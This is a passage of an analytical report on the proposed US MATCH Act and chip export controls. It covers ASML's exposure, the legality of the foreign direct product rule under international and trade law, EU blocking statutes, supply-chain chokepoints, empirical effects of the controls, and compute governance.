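Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, voiced serious concerns about the bill on 30 November. People's Daily Online quotes him as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", which leaves room for stricter European controls if the allies negotiate them. Supporters can point out that the bill begins with negotiation and that the Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement the best path. But European governments would be negotiating under a deadline and would face American controls if they refused.

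Sjoerdsma was also asked whether Dutch or European law could protect companies from the Act. In written answers of 15 June, Sjoerdsma (2026) said that European law offered several ways to limit the effects of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but declined to speculate about using any of them. He gave no direct answer on whether a servicing ban could expose ASML or its suppliers to claims for breach of contract.

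Neither Japan's government nor Tokyo Electron seems to have made a comparable public protest, though both have a lot at stake. Japan would have to add a presumption of denial to controls that currently name no target country, and Tokyo Electron sells many of the etching and deposition tools that the bill could cover. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, along with ASML. Japanese officials may prefer to negotiate in private, as they did before announcing their controls in 2023, so their silence is not good evidence that they would accept the bill.

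ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had criticised American-led restrictions before the bill existed. According to Bits&Chips, he called them "economically motivated" at an investor conference, and in 2025 he told The Economist that Europe "shouldn't be dictated by anyone else".

### How much ASML could lose

China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected the share to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to the question that the member of parliament submitted on 10 April and Sjoerdsma answered in May. Faisal gave the same 20% forecast on 4 December. Much of the decline therefore came before any MATCH Act controls, so estimates based on 2025 sales would overstate the Act's effect.

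In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article drawing on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. If that were 20% of ASML's revenue, the total would be

$9 billion ÷ 0.20 = $45 billion,

which is roughly the company's size. The estimate thus seems to count almost all of ASML's Chinese business. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because ASML could keep supplying existing foreign-owned factories and selling some less advanced machines to Chinese plants outside the restricted group.

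Investors were moderately concerned about the bill. ASML's shares fell 4.1% in one day in April, and a JPMorgan analyst estimated that the bill could reduce earnings per share by up to 10%, according to Circlo. Servicing matters to these forecasts because it brings in revenue for years after a sale. The December terms would let ASML apply for permission to continue, so its losses would depend heavily on how many applications the US government approved.

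### China's threats

China criticised the bill in May, before talks with the United States in Beijing, and in July denounced the plan to add it to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains. It has not announced a specific penalty for ASML, but its April 2026 regulations against foreign jurisdiction would let officials put a company on the "malicious entity list" for carrying out the American controls. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that China's countermeasures could also apply outside China.

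Servicing would be the most difficult issue for ASML, because China could penalise it for refusing to maintain a customer's machines and the United States could penalise it for continuing without a licence. The Dutch government also knows from the Nexperia dispute that Chinese retaliation can hurt European carmakers.

### Removing the American parts

ASML might try to escape US jurisdiction by building its immersion machines without American components. The first obstacle is the laser that produces the ultraviolet light, which ASML's San Diego subsidiary makes. The main alternative supplier is Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. To switch, ASML would have to test the new laser with the machine's optics and software and persuade customers to accept the change. Japan would also have to allow the sale, and the House text lists deep ultraviolet light sources among the components that Washington should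 consider controlling.

ASML would then have to replace every module from its factory in Connecticut, every part from other American suppliers and any American software, because both versions of the bill cover foreign products with any US content.

A machine with no American parts could still fall under US law because of its chips, as it can under the December 2024 equipment rule. Both texts cover foreign products containing chips "presumptively" designed or made with technology, software or equipment subject to the EAR. To avoid this, ASML would need replacement chips from factories that used no American tools, and in many cases new chips designed without American software. No supplier outside China could offer a full set today, and buying from China would create a new dependence.

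The redesign would take years, far longer than the 150 days allowed, and ASML would still depend on American suppliers for the rest of its business. Its most advanced EUV machines, which it already cannot sell to China, use a light source that was developed in San Diego and has no second supplier. If Washington cut off the light source in response to unlicensed sales of immersion machines, ASML could lose much more than its Chinese revenue.

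## Whether the controls are lawful

The Dutch government says the MATCH Act would exceed American authority. Whether it is right depends on when international law lets one state regulate what foreigners do in another. Congress can override international law within the American legal system, so a US court can uphold a control that violates the rights of the Netherlands or Taiwan.

### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

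Under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding, a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. Voetelink sets out the accepted kinds of connection, of which four could apply to export controls:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including the last part of something that began abroad.
- **Nationality.** It may regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere.
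- **Effects.** It may regulate foreign conduct that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on its territory. American courts developed this ground for cartels, and lawyers still disagree about how far it extends.
- **Protection.** It may regulate foreigners abroad if their conduct threatens its security or another vital interest. The standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting its currency.

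Many of the US chip controls are easy to justify legally. William Dodge, an American law professor, accepts in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* (Transnational Litigation Blog) that the United States may restrict shipments from its own territory and forbid its own engineers to help Chinese chip factories. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is harder to justify because it also binds foreigners abroad.

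In one hypothetical sale, a Taiwanese foundry makes a British-designed AI processor for a Chinese military laboratory. In another, adapted from an example by Teter, a French factory that uses American testing equipment sells robot vacuum cleaners to a Chinese server maker whose Entity List entry carries footnote 4.

| Ground | AI processor for a military laboratory | Vacuum cleaners for a listed server maker |
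|---|---|---|
| Territory | No: everything happens abroad | No, for the same reason |
| Nationality | No: none of the parties is American, and goods have no nationality | No, for the same reason |
| Effects | Doubtful: any harm depends on what the laboratory does later | No |
| Protection | Probably | Only if supplying this company with anything at all is a threat |

The protective principle does not perfectly fit even the first sale. The Restatement, an influential American summary of foreign relations law, describes the principle as covering conduct "directed against" a state's security, and the foundry only wants to make money. Dodge concludes that none of the traditional grounds covers the FDPR, and doubts that the origin of a technology is a genuine connection. Voetelink thinks the protective principle can justify the rules because the list of vital interests is open-ended, but he calls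 the move from espionage to China's development of AI "a big step". He wants the US government to explain more clearly how each new version protects American security.

Voetelink's view seems more convincing for the military sale, because the danger to the United States doesn't depend on the foundry's motives. It seems less convincing for the vacuum cleaners. Voetelink defended the Huawei rule by citing the risk that Huawei's equipment could let China spy on American networks. That risk is a good reason to keep the equipment out of those networks, but a weaker reason to stop Huawei from buying ordinary goods.

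Other governments' reactions also matter, because customary law develops from what states do and accept. Dodge pointed out in 2023 that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not protested against the chip rules as Europe did in 1982. Their silence helped the American case, though they may have had diplomatic reasons for it. The Dutch protests of 2026 make it harder to claim that allies accept this kind of jurisdiction, although they concern a bill rather than the existing rules.

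### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main agreement on goods, restricts export controls. Article I requires members to treat similar goods equally regardless of which member they are going to, and Article XI bans most export restrictions other than duties. Requiring a licence for sales to Chinese buyers but not to German buyers seems to violate both. But Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, found no case deciding whether security-based export controls violate Article I. It is also unclear how these articles apply when one member restricts shipments from another member's territory.

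The United States relies on the exception in Article XXI. That exception allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or goods supplied to a military establishment, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

The United States reads "which it considers" as leaving the whole decision to the member that invokes the exception. That view has a long history. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged US export licensing and warned that practically anything could count as "war potential". The GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining whether the licensing violated Article I.

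A WTO panel took a narrower view in April 2019, in a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia. Under its approach:

1. The panel, not the member, decides whether a war or emergency exists.
2. The member defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. It cannot relabel a trade interest as a security interest.
3. The member decides what is necessary, but there must be a plausible link between its action and the interest it wants to protect.

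Russia passed this test. Saudi Arabia failed part of it in 2020, because its refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster had no plausible connection to protecting the country from terrorism. In December 2022, panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium and of origin labels for goods from Hong Kong, because they found no emergency serious enough to qualify in either dispute.

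Jaffe thinks the chip controls would be easier to defend under the category for military supplies, which includes goods supplied "indirectly". No panel has set a test for it. Reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls would help the United States defend its restrictions on AI processors, but would not help it defend a ban on vacuum cleaners. Jaffe considers the overall dispute a close call.

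China brought its WTO complaint in December 2022, two months after the first AI chip controls. It accused the United States of using security as a pretext for preserving its technological lead, and of using the FDPR to make other members restrict exports too. The US trade representative's spokesman replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). The United States still agreed to consultations and let Taiwan join them. In the letter accepting Taiwan's request, Pagán (2023), the American ambassador, repeated that WTO dispute settlement could not review such issues.

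China expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but by April 2026 the case had not gone to a panel. Winning would probably achieve little, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to this body, which has no members, and so suspend the ruling indefinitely. The United States did this with both of the December 2022 decisions. China may also be reluctant to seek a narrow reading of the security exception, since it might need the exception to defend its own rare-earth controls.

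### Teter's argument

Teter applies the good-faith standard to the versions of the FDPR that cover companies marked with a footnote on the Entity List. Teter argues that because these versions have no product test, they ban selling these companies goods that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets almost everyone else buy. If BIS thought these goods were dangerous, it could put them on its control list.

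Teter accepts that a total ban may have been a good-faith measure against Huawei, or would be if the buyer made missiles. But the Entity List now includes hundreds of companies with large civilian businesses. Washington also suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China's suspension of rare-earth controls, which Teter takes as a sign that the real motive is economic. Teter concludes that the Entity List versions of the foreign direct product rule probably violate international law, or soon will.

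The missing product test supports this argument better than the evidence about bargaining does, at least for footnotes 1 and 4. BIS kept the footnotes in force during the truce and suspended only their extension to companies that listed parties own. Rare earths also go into missiles, so the United States gained some security from the exchange as well as an economic benefit. Trump's offer to allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue is a better example of charging for access to something the government had called dangerous, but it involved the advanced computing rule, which does have a product test.

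Teter also argues that BIS has exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and since the *Charming Betsy* case of 1804, American courts have tried not to read ambiguous statutes in ways that violate international law. On this reading, BIS cannot claim more jurisdiction than international law allows. The Act also calls for limits on unilateral controls and attention to American competitiveness. Its provision on the Entity List refers to weapons, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not to economic policy.

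The MATCH Act would largely remove this second objection for the equipment it covers, because Congress itself would have ordered the controls. It would not affect the objection under international law.

### The replies

The best defence of a rule without a product test is that ordinary goods can have military uses. A supercomputer that simulates nuclear explosions needs commercial disk drives, cables and cooling pumps. If BIS put all of these on its control list, it would burden harmless buyers around the world to stop a few dangerous ones. Naming the dangerous buyers is simpler. A listed company might also pass commercial goods on to the military, and neither the seller nor BIS can easily track them after delivery. These are good reasons to cover most computer parts, but BIS could probably exempt household goods without weakening the controls much.

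The government can point out that the Act expressly covers reexports and in-country transfers by "foreign persons". Voetelink considers the Act's intended reach clear enough to overcome US courts' usual presumption that a law applies only inside the United States. In 2018 Congress also kept in force the existing regulations, which already included the FDPR. But the versions of the FDPR in those regulations had product tests, so keeping them is weak evidence that Congress approved of a rule without one.

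Another defence is that a state may set conditions on the use of its technology. Brewster (2023) explains in *New Global Corporate Regulatory Power* that a foreign company enters the American market when it buys American equipment, which gives the United States a basis for regulating what the company makes with it. If the United States can block the sale of an etching machine, it can presumably allow the sale on condition that nothing made with the machine goes to Huawei.

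This argument is strong when the buyer knew the condition in advance. It is weaker when applied to a foundry that bought its machines years before the 2020 Huawei rule, and weaker still for a toolmaker whose only connection to the United States is a chip from that foundry.

Even so, the United States can generally refuse to sell either company anything more. Dodge cites two specialists in sanctions law, Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert, who regard most refusals of access to the American market as the loss of a privilege rather than a right. Foundries comply mainly because they could lose their American suppliers, and that threat may therefore be lawful even where the FDPR itself is not. Fining or imprisoning a foreigner for a sale abroad is harder to defend, because the government then needs jurisdiction over the sale.

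Brewster doubts that legal principles will settle the matter. Customary law lets several states regulate the same conduct and doesn't require the one with the weaker interest to give way, so the outcome usually depends on which government can enforce its claim.

### Why courts have hardly tested the rules

A company can normally ask a US court to overturn an agency decision that is arbitrary or has no basis in statute, but the 2018 Act rules out this kind of review for most export control decisions. A company can still claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but must show that BIS plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. The federal appeals court in Washington has compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a last-minute long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

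Two companies lost such claims in that court in July 2022. FedEx had challenged its liability for shipping customers' packages in breach of the rules (Millett, 2022). Eleven days later, the court decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022). BIS had put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. Changji denied the allegation and argued that the Act did not allow listings for human rights abuses.

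The government answered that Congress had "nowhere prohibited" listing companies that posed other kinds of threat, according to MLex (2022). The court largely agreed. It relied on a clause that lets the commerce secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, and on the deference that courts owe the executive in foreign affairs.

The court was deciding only whether to grant Changji temporary relief, and the case did not involve the FDPR. Still, the court's broad reading of the clause counts against Teter's argument about the statute. Teter thinks the court misread the Act. Teter adds that protecting human rights is at least one of the Act's stated aims, which gives a later court a way to distinguish the case.

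In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, still expects courts to uphold BIS's broad national security decisions. That is probably right, because the ruling matters most in ordinary judicial review, which the Act mostly excludes.

Courts can review civil penalties, so the best test of the FDPR would come from a company that refused to settle, but few would take the risk. If Seagate had fought its case instead of settling for $300 million, it would have risked a fine of up to $2.2 billion, twice the value of its sales to Huawei, and an order cutting it off from American technology. In February 2026, Applied Materials also settled, for $252 million, over machines it had assembled in South Korea and sent to SMIC without licences, according to Mondaq's *2025 in Review*. Companies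 that stop selling to listed buyers have no penalty to challenge.

Foreign governments also lack a good forum for challenging the controls. The International Court of Justice could hear a claim that the FDPR violates their sovereignty only if the United States agreed, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it. Sovereign immunity protects the United States in its own courts. A foreign court can consider whether the controls are lawful in a dispute between two companies, as a Dutch court did in the Sensor case, but its judgment does not bind BIS.

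### What blocking statutes can do

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted one in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. European companies may not comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and European courts may not enforce judgments based on them. Companies can sue for losses the listed laws cause them. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying a listed law can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

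When the Commission updated the annex to the EU blocking statute in 2018, it listed American laws on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Unless the EAR is listed, ASML does not break the statute by obeying BIS. The Commission can add laws to the annex if the European Parliament and member governments do not object. The Protection of Trading Interests Act, which Britain used in 1982, is more flexible because ministers can apply it to a new foreign measure by order.

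Adding the EAR to the EU's blocking statute would give European companies a legal reason to refuse American demands, but it could also expose them to penalties from both the EU and the United States. No European statute can make an American supplier sell ASML a laser. Companies can also hide their reasons for ending a contract. In 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet services of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch after the United States renewed its sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company does not generally have to explain why it ended such a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. The court also told German judges to consider whether forcing the company to continue the contract would cost it too much.

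The statute has been more useful as a bargaining tool. In 1998, after the EU had adopted the statute and begun a WTO case, the US agreed to waive some of the penalties that threatened European investors. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 may be a better response to the MATCH Act. It allows the EU to retaliate, for example with tariffs or limits on public contracts, when a foreign government uses trade pressure to change European policy. The immediate cost would fall on American exporters instead of ASML. But a large majority of member governments would first have to agree that the American pressure was coercion, and those with little chip industry might not want to risk a trade war over Dutch machines.

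## Who holds power over the supply of advanced chips

Courts and treaties are unlikely to settle the dispute over American chip controls, so the reach of the controls depends on who can enforce them. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain this kind of power with their theory of weaponized interdependence, which starts with how business networks grow. A bank gains most by joining the payment network that other banks already use, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Leaving is hard because a rival network has to persuade many users to move at the same time.

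One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, a messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Bankers built it to save time and money, but governments with authority over a hub like SWIFT can also use it to watch their adversaries or shut them out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

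A government can exploit a network's hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and the institutions to command it. Farrell and Newman argue that the US government could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet. When the hubs are in several countries, governments may have to work together.

Chips fit the theory less neatly than payments do. A bank excluded from SWIFT loses the service at once, but a chip factory keeps the machines it has bought. Two of the most important hubs, TSMC and ASML, are also outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) reaches them by extending US authority over toolmakers in California to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that uses their tools, and, since December 2024, to some foreign machines that contain TSMC's chips.

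This kind of jurisdiction lasts only as long as the foundry needs the tools. If ASML replaced every American part and every chip made with American equipment, the Netherlands would still have jurisdiction over the company, but the United States might not. The United States does have the institutions it needs to use its position. BIS can write a new rule without returning to Congress, and courts seldom review its actions. Foundries also send BIS quarterly reports on some of their customers, which gives it a modest version of the panopticon effect.

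*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition that gives a state a "bargaining advantage". This phrase describes the chip trade better than "control" because the other side usually has something to bargain with.

### Where the chokepoints are

Market shares roughly show where the hubs are. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) cover foundries and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), respectively, in the second quarter of 2026. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined share of the three leading design-software companies at more than 85%, while TrendForce forecast 75% for 2025. The higher figure includes Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025, which may explain part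 of the difference. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes ASML as almost the only maker of both extreme ultraviolet (EUV) and immersion lithography machines. The figures below for American tools, Japanese materials, AI processors and cloud services are rough industry estimates for 2025.

| Chokepoint | Main suppliers and share | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens: 75% to over 85% | United States; Siemens is German-owned |
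| Deposition, etching and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA: about 40% of all chipmaking equipment sales | United States |
| Advanced lithography | ASML: all EUV machines, almost all immersion machines | Netherlands |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography | Several Japanese companies: about 90% of advanced grades | Japan |
| Chip manufacturing for other companies | TSMC: 72.5% | Taiwan |
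| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea; Micron is American |
| AI processors | Nvidia: about 80% | United States |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google: about 60% | United States |
| Refined rare earths | Chinese companies: about 90% | China |

A supplier's legal importance can far exceed its market share. American toolmakers have about 40% of equipment sales, but the US government can claim jurisdiction over nearly every advanced chip because, under the FDPR, a single essential American tool is enough to bring a factory's chips under US law.

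Market share can also overstate a foundry's ability to make advanced chips. SMIC had 5.4% of the foundry market, close behind Samsung's 5.9%, but TrendForce attributes SMIC's recent growth mainly to parts for PCs and notebooks and to supporting chips for AI servers. That growth does not show that SMIC can make AI processors as well as Samsung can.

### Who can use them

The power a chokepoint gives its holder depends on whether the holder can act alone, whether others can refuse its demands, and whether they can do without what it controls.

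| Holder | Can it act alone? | Can others refuse? | Can others do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, over American suppliers; over foreign ones it relies on the FDPR | Companies can, but risk losing American supplies | Not for leading-edge chips; increasingly for older ones |
| Netherlands | Yes, over ASML's exports | Buyers cannot make ASML ship without a licence, but Washington can threaten its parts | Not for EUV machines |
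| Japan | Yes, over its tools and materials | Buyers cannot force a shipment | Only after long testing of substitutes |
| Taiwan | Legally yes, but it depends on Washington for its defence | Buyers cannot force a shipment | Not for most leading AI processors |
| South Korea | Yes, over memory made in Korea | Buyers cannot force a shipment | Partly, since Micron also makes HBM |
| Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies | Only within the export rules | Customers can, but have few alternatives | TSMC is the hardest to replace |
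| China | Yes, over rare earths and goods finished in China | Buyers cannot force a shipment | Probably, after several years of investment |

Most governments in the table can stop a shipment from their own territory, but the United States is unusual in how often it can also stop one between two other countries. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that allies often have no equivalent of the FDPR or the Entity List.

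### Washington's hold over foreign companies

The best evidence for American power is how foreign companies have behaved. TSMC gave up Huawei, a major customer, within months of the 2020 rule. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the extraterritorial controls had "proven effective", and wanted to suspend allies' exemptions from the controls on chipmaking equipment until those allies fully matched US restrictions.

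The record supports that proposal less than it seems to. It comes mostly from makers of chips and other electronics, and complying cost TSMC little. The leading Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have mostly been exempt from the equipment FDPR since it began, so nobody knows whether they and their governments would accept it as quietly, when they might have to give up much more than TSMC did.

Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by a policy consultancy, estimates that a fully enforced ban on immersion machines would cripple China's ability to make leading-edge processors at scale. Full enforcement would be difficult because Washington would need the Dutch government to cooperate, or at least ASML to comply against its government's wishes.

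The US government can also block a sale more easily than it can make one happen. It approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but the shipments ended anyway.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Another view is that the companies hold the power, because BIS depends on them to make its rules work. Foundries and packagers estimate transistor counts, and TSMC screens its own customers. A private company found TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors.

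Companies also influence the rules. Nvidia designed successive chips to fall just below the thresholds and helped remove a chip measure from the 2025 defence bill. In November 2026, buyers headquartered in the United States won an exemption from the new licence requirement for five countries.

Companies such as Nvidia and TSMC have more influence over the terms of the controls than over whether controls exist. Nvidia could not prevent the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, and TSMC stopped certain shipments to China in November 2024 when the US government told it to. The companies' main advantage is that they have information BIS lacks, so BIS cannot easily tell whether a foundry was deceived or did not check carefully.

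### The allies' veto

Allied governments could obstruct the controls more than they do. The Netherlands left ASML's older immersion machines uncontrolled for a year after Washington had restricted them. CSIS found that allies generally have the legal authority to restrict some advanced chips and equipment that the multilateral regimes do not cover, so the gaps in their controls are partly a choice.

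An ally's power over US chip controls falls short of a veto. It can decline to add its own controls, but Washington can still apply the foreign direct product rule to that ally's companies. European governments defeated a similar US claim of jurisdiction in 1982 by openly resisting it, but no government has gone that far over chips.

The allies have reasons for restraint. They rely on American military protection, ASML relies on American parts, and withholding its machines in retaliation would hurt ASML too. The allies have the most power when Washington wants something from them that it cannot easily compel, such as inspections, customs checks and the refusal of thousands of individual licences. The MATCH Act would test how far the Netherlands is willing to use that power.

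### Dependence in both directions

In 2019, Farrell and Newman counted China among the few powers increasingly able to exploit interdependence. In October 2025, China's rare-earth controls helped persuade Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule, and its ban on Nexperia's exports disrupted carmakers abroad.

The two countries' positions are not equal, though. The main US controls on AI chips stayed in force during the truce, and BIS added the data-centre rule in November 2026. China's leverage has held back one broad American measure but has not forced Washington to remove the older ones.

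Rare-earth controls can cause damage faster than chip controls, but they probably won't stay effective as long. Other countries know how to refine rare earths and mostly stopped because China did it more cheaply, whereas no company other than ASML has managed to build a commercial EUV machine.

Who holds the most power depends on the product. Washington has the strongest position in AI processors, where the designer, the software and many of the tools are American. In chipmaking equipment, it must either get the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate or risk a confrontation with them. When it extends controls to ordinary parts and thousands of civilian companies, China has more ways to retaliate, and Washington has less reason to accept the consequences.

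### What the controls have cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its restricted lists. It compares these suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than general market movements would predict. The average loss was $857 million, and the sample had 156 suppliers:

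156 × $857 million ≈ $134 billion,

which the study rounds to $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison group and their employment by 6.6%, but their investment did not fall significantly. Three years later they had not made up for the lost customers in the United States or in allied countries.

The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese companies that BIS had not listed. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than the comparison group did, and formed at least 60% fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that a customer would pass goods to a listed company or be listed next. The threat of penalties thus has a wider effect than the rules themselves, and American companies bear some of the cost.

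These figures cover many industries and mostly predate the controls on AI chips, so they don't show what those controls cost Nvidia or Lam Research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) doesn't show this either, because it models a hypothetical full separation of American chip companies from the Chinese market. More than a third of the American companies in a spring 2025 survey by a US-China business group reported negative effects from export controls, according to AFP's *American firms flag hit from US export controls targeting China* (2025).

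Lower revenue could eventually reduce research, but the evidence for that is weak so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty companies that found no harm to innovation. This is consistent with Crosignani and colleagues' finding on investment.

### Whether foreign companies comply

Two studies of monthly trade data reached different conclusions about third countries. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) uses data up to September 2023. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, uses data up to August 2024.

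| Exports to China | Hayakawa | Bonnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | Processors fell | Fell 22% to 36% |
| American chipmaking tools | Fell | No significant change |
| European chipmaking tools | Fell (Netherlands) | Rose 139% (EU) |
| Japanese chipmaking tools | No significant change | Rose 65% |
| Taiwanese chips | No significant change in the main type | Fell 26% |

Bonnet and colleagues compared the change in sales of controlled products to China with the change in two other groups: the same products sold elsewhere, and uncontrolled chip-related products sold to China. For tools from all the third countries together, their estimate was 0.508 on a logarithmic scale, which means a rise of

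e^0.508 − 1 ≈ 66%,

or about $11.5 billion a year. A stricter version, which allows for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, gives 0.313, or about 37%.

The dates probably explain much of the disagreement. Dutch tool exports to China jumped starting in May 2023, so Hayakawa's data include only the first months of the boom. Chinese factories were also rushing to buy before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, so some of the increase may have been purchases they would otherwise have made later.

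Bonnet and colleagues read the rise as a sign that Washington had limited success in enforcing its policies abroad. But BIS had no FDPR for chipmaking tools until December 2024, after their data end. The boom in tools therefore happened where the FDPR did not apply, and is little evidence of whether companies obey it.

For chips, which the FDPR did cover, the results are more consistent with compliance. Bonnet and colleagues found that third countries' sales did not increase significantly overall and that Taiwan's sales fell. Hayakawa found that Korean memory exports to China fell after BIS tightened the FDPR. Hayakawa also cites earlier joint research which found that Japanese exports of phones and related equipment fell after the August 2020 Huawei rule.

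Kim and Cho, in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, also found a significant fall in exports after October 2022, especially in memory, along with lower prices. Memory prices were falling worldwide at the time, so the effect of the controls is hard to isolate. Customs codes also limit all these studies because they do not separate AI processors from ordinary chips.

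### Replacing American suppliers

Foreign companies were looking for ways to avoid American parts even before the Huawei FDPR, Swanson and McCabe reported in *Donald Trump effort to keep US tech out of China* in February 2020. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that US controls on toolmakers have since "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace them with Chinese and third-country suppliers. A companion paper on design software finds that American companies are still dominant, but their market share is slowly declining.

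CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* disputes that the controls caused China's drive to replace foreign tools, because the drive began before them. Both accounts can be partly right, since the Chinese government had long wanted domestic suppliers, but a factory manager had little reason to risk a worse Chinese machine while an American one was available.

Crosignani and colleagues found evidence of such switching. After a listing, Chinese companies formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Non-American companies that already supplied these customers also gained revenue. However, the number of suppliers does not measure whether the replacements were as good.

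The process is uneven in memory chips. According to Counterpoint Research, the Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the world DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026. But the three established suppliers still held almost all of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Governing AI through its chips

Some researchers want governments to use the same chokepoints to make AI safer, an approach called compute governance. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Governments could register large chip clusters, require chips to report their location, or allow big training runs only under agreed safety rules.

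*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can check how buyers use chips after a sale, detect diversion through other countries and prevent remote access, but do not provide the means to do so. It therefore argues for building mechanisms for these tasks into the hardware. Nvidia could add them to its products, and TSMC could refuse to make chips without them, but neither could add them to a processor that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures.

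This creates a tension between using the chokepoints now and keeping them for later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Chinese self-sufficiency as a possible unintended effect of export controls, one that would put future on-chip mechanisms out of reach. But if the US waits, China might become self-sufficient anyway and would have better American chips in the meantime.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, ranks US jurisdiction over American companies that operate data centres abroad as potentially Washington's most far-reaching power after the chip controls. It suggests this jurisdiction may matter more as foreign buyers find substitutes for the controlled chips. Washington would probably have to negotiate its use with the host countries.

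A purely American system could cover most of the world's advanced AI computing for some years, but it would not cover China's domestic chips and would depend on each administration's priorities. Washington has already put a price on access to the H200, so other governments have reason to doubt that it would use its position only for safety. A system that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be harder to abandon or sell exemptions from, because all four control stages of production that the United States cannot replace. Limits on AI development inside China would still need Beijing's agreement.
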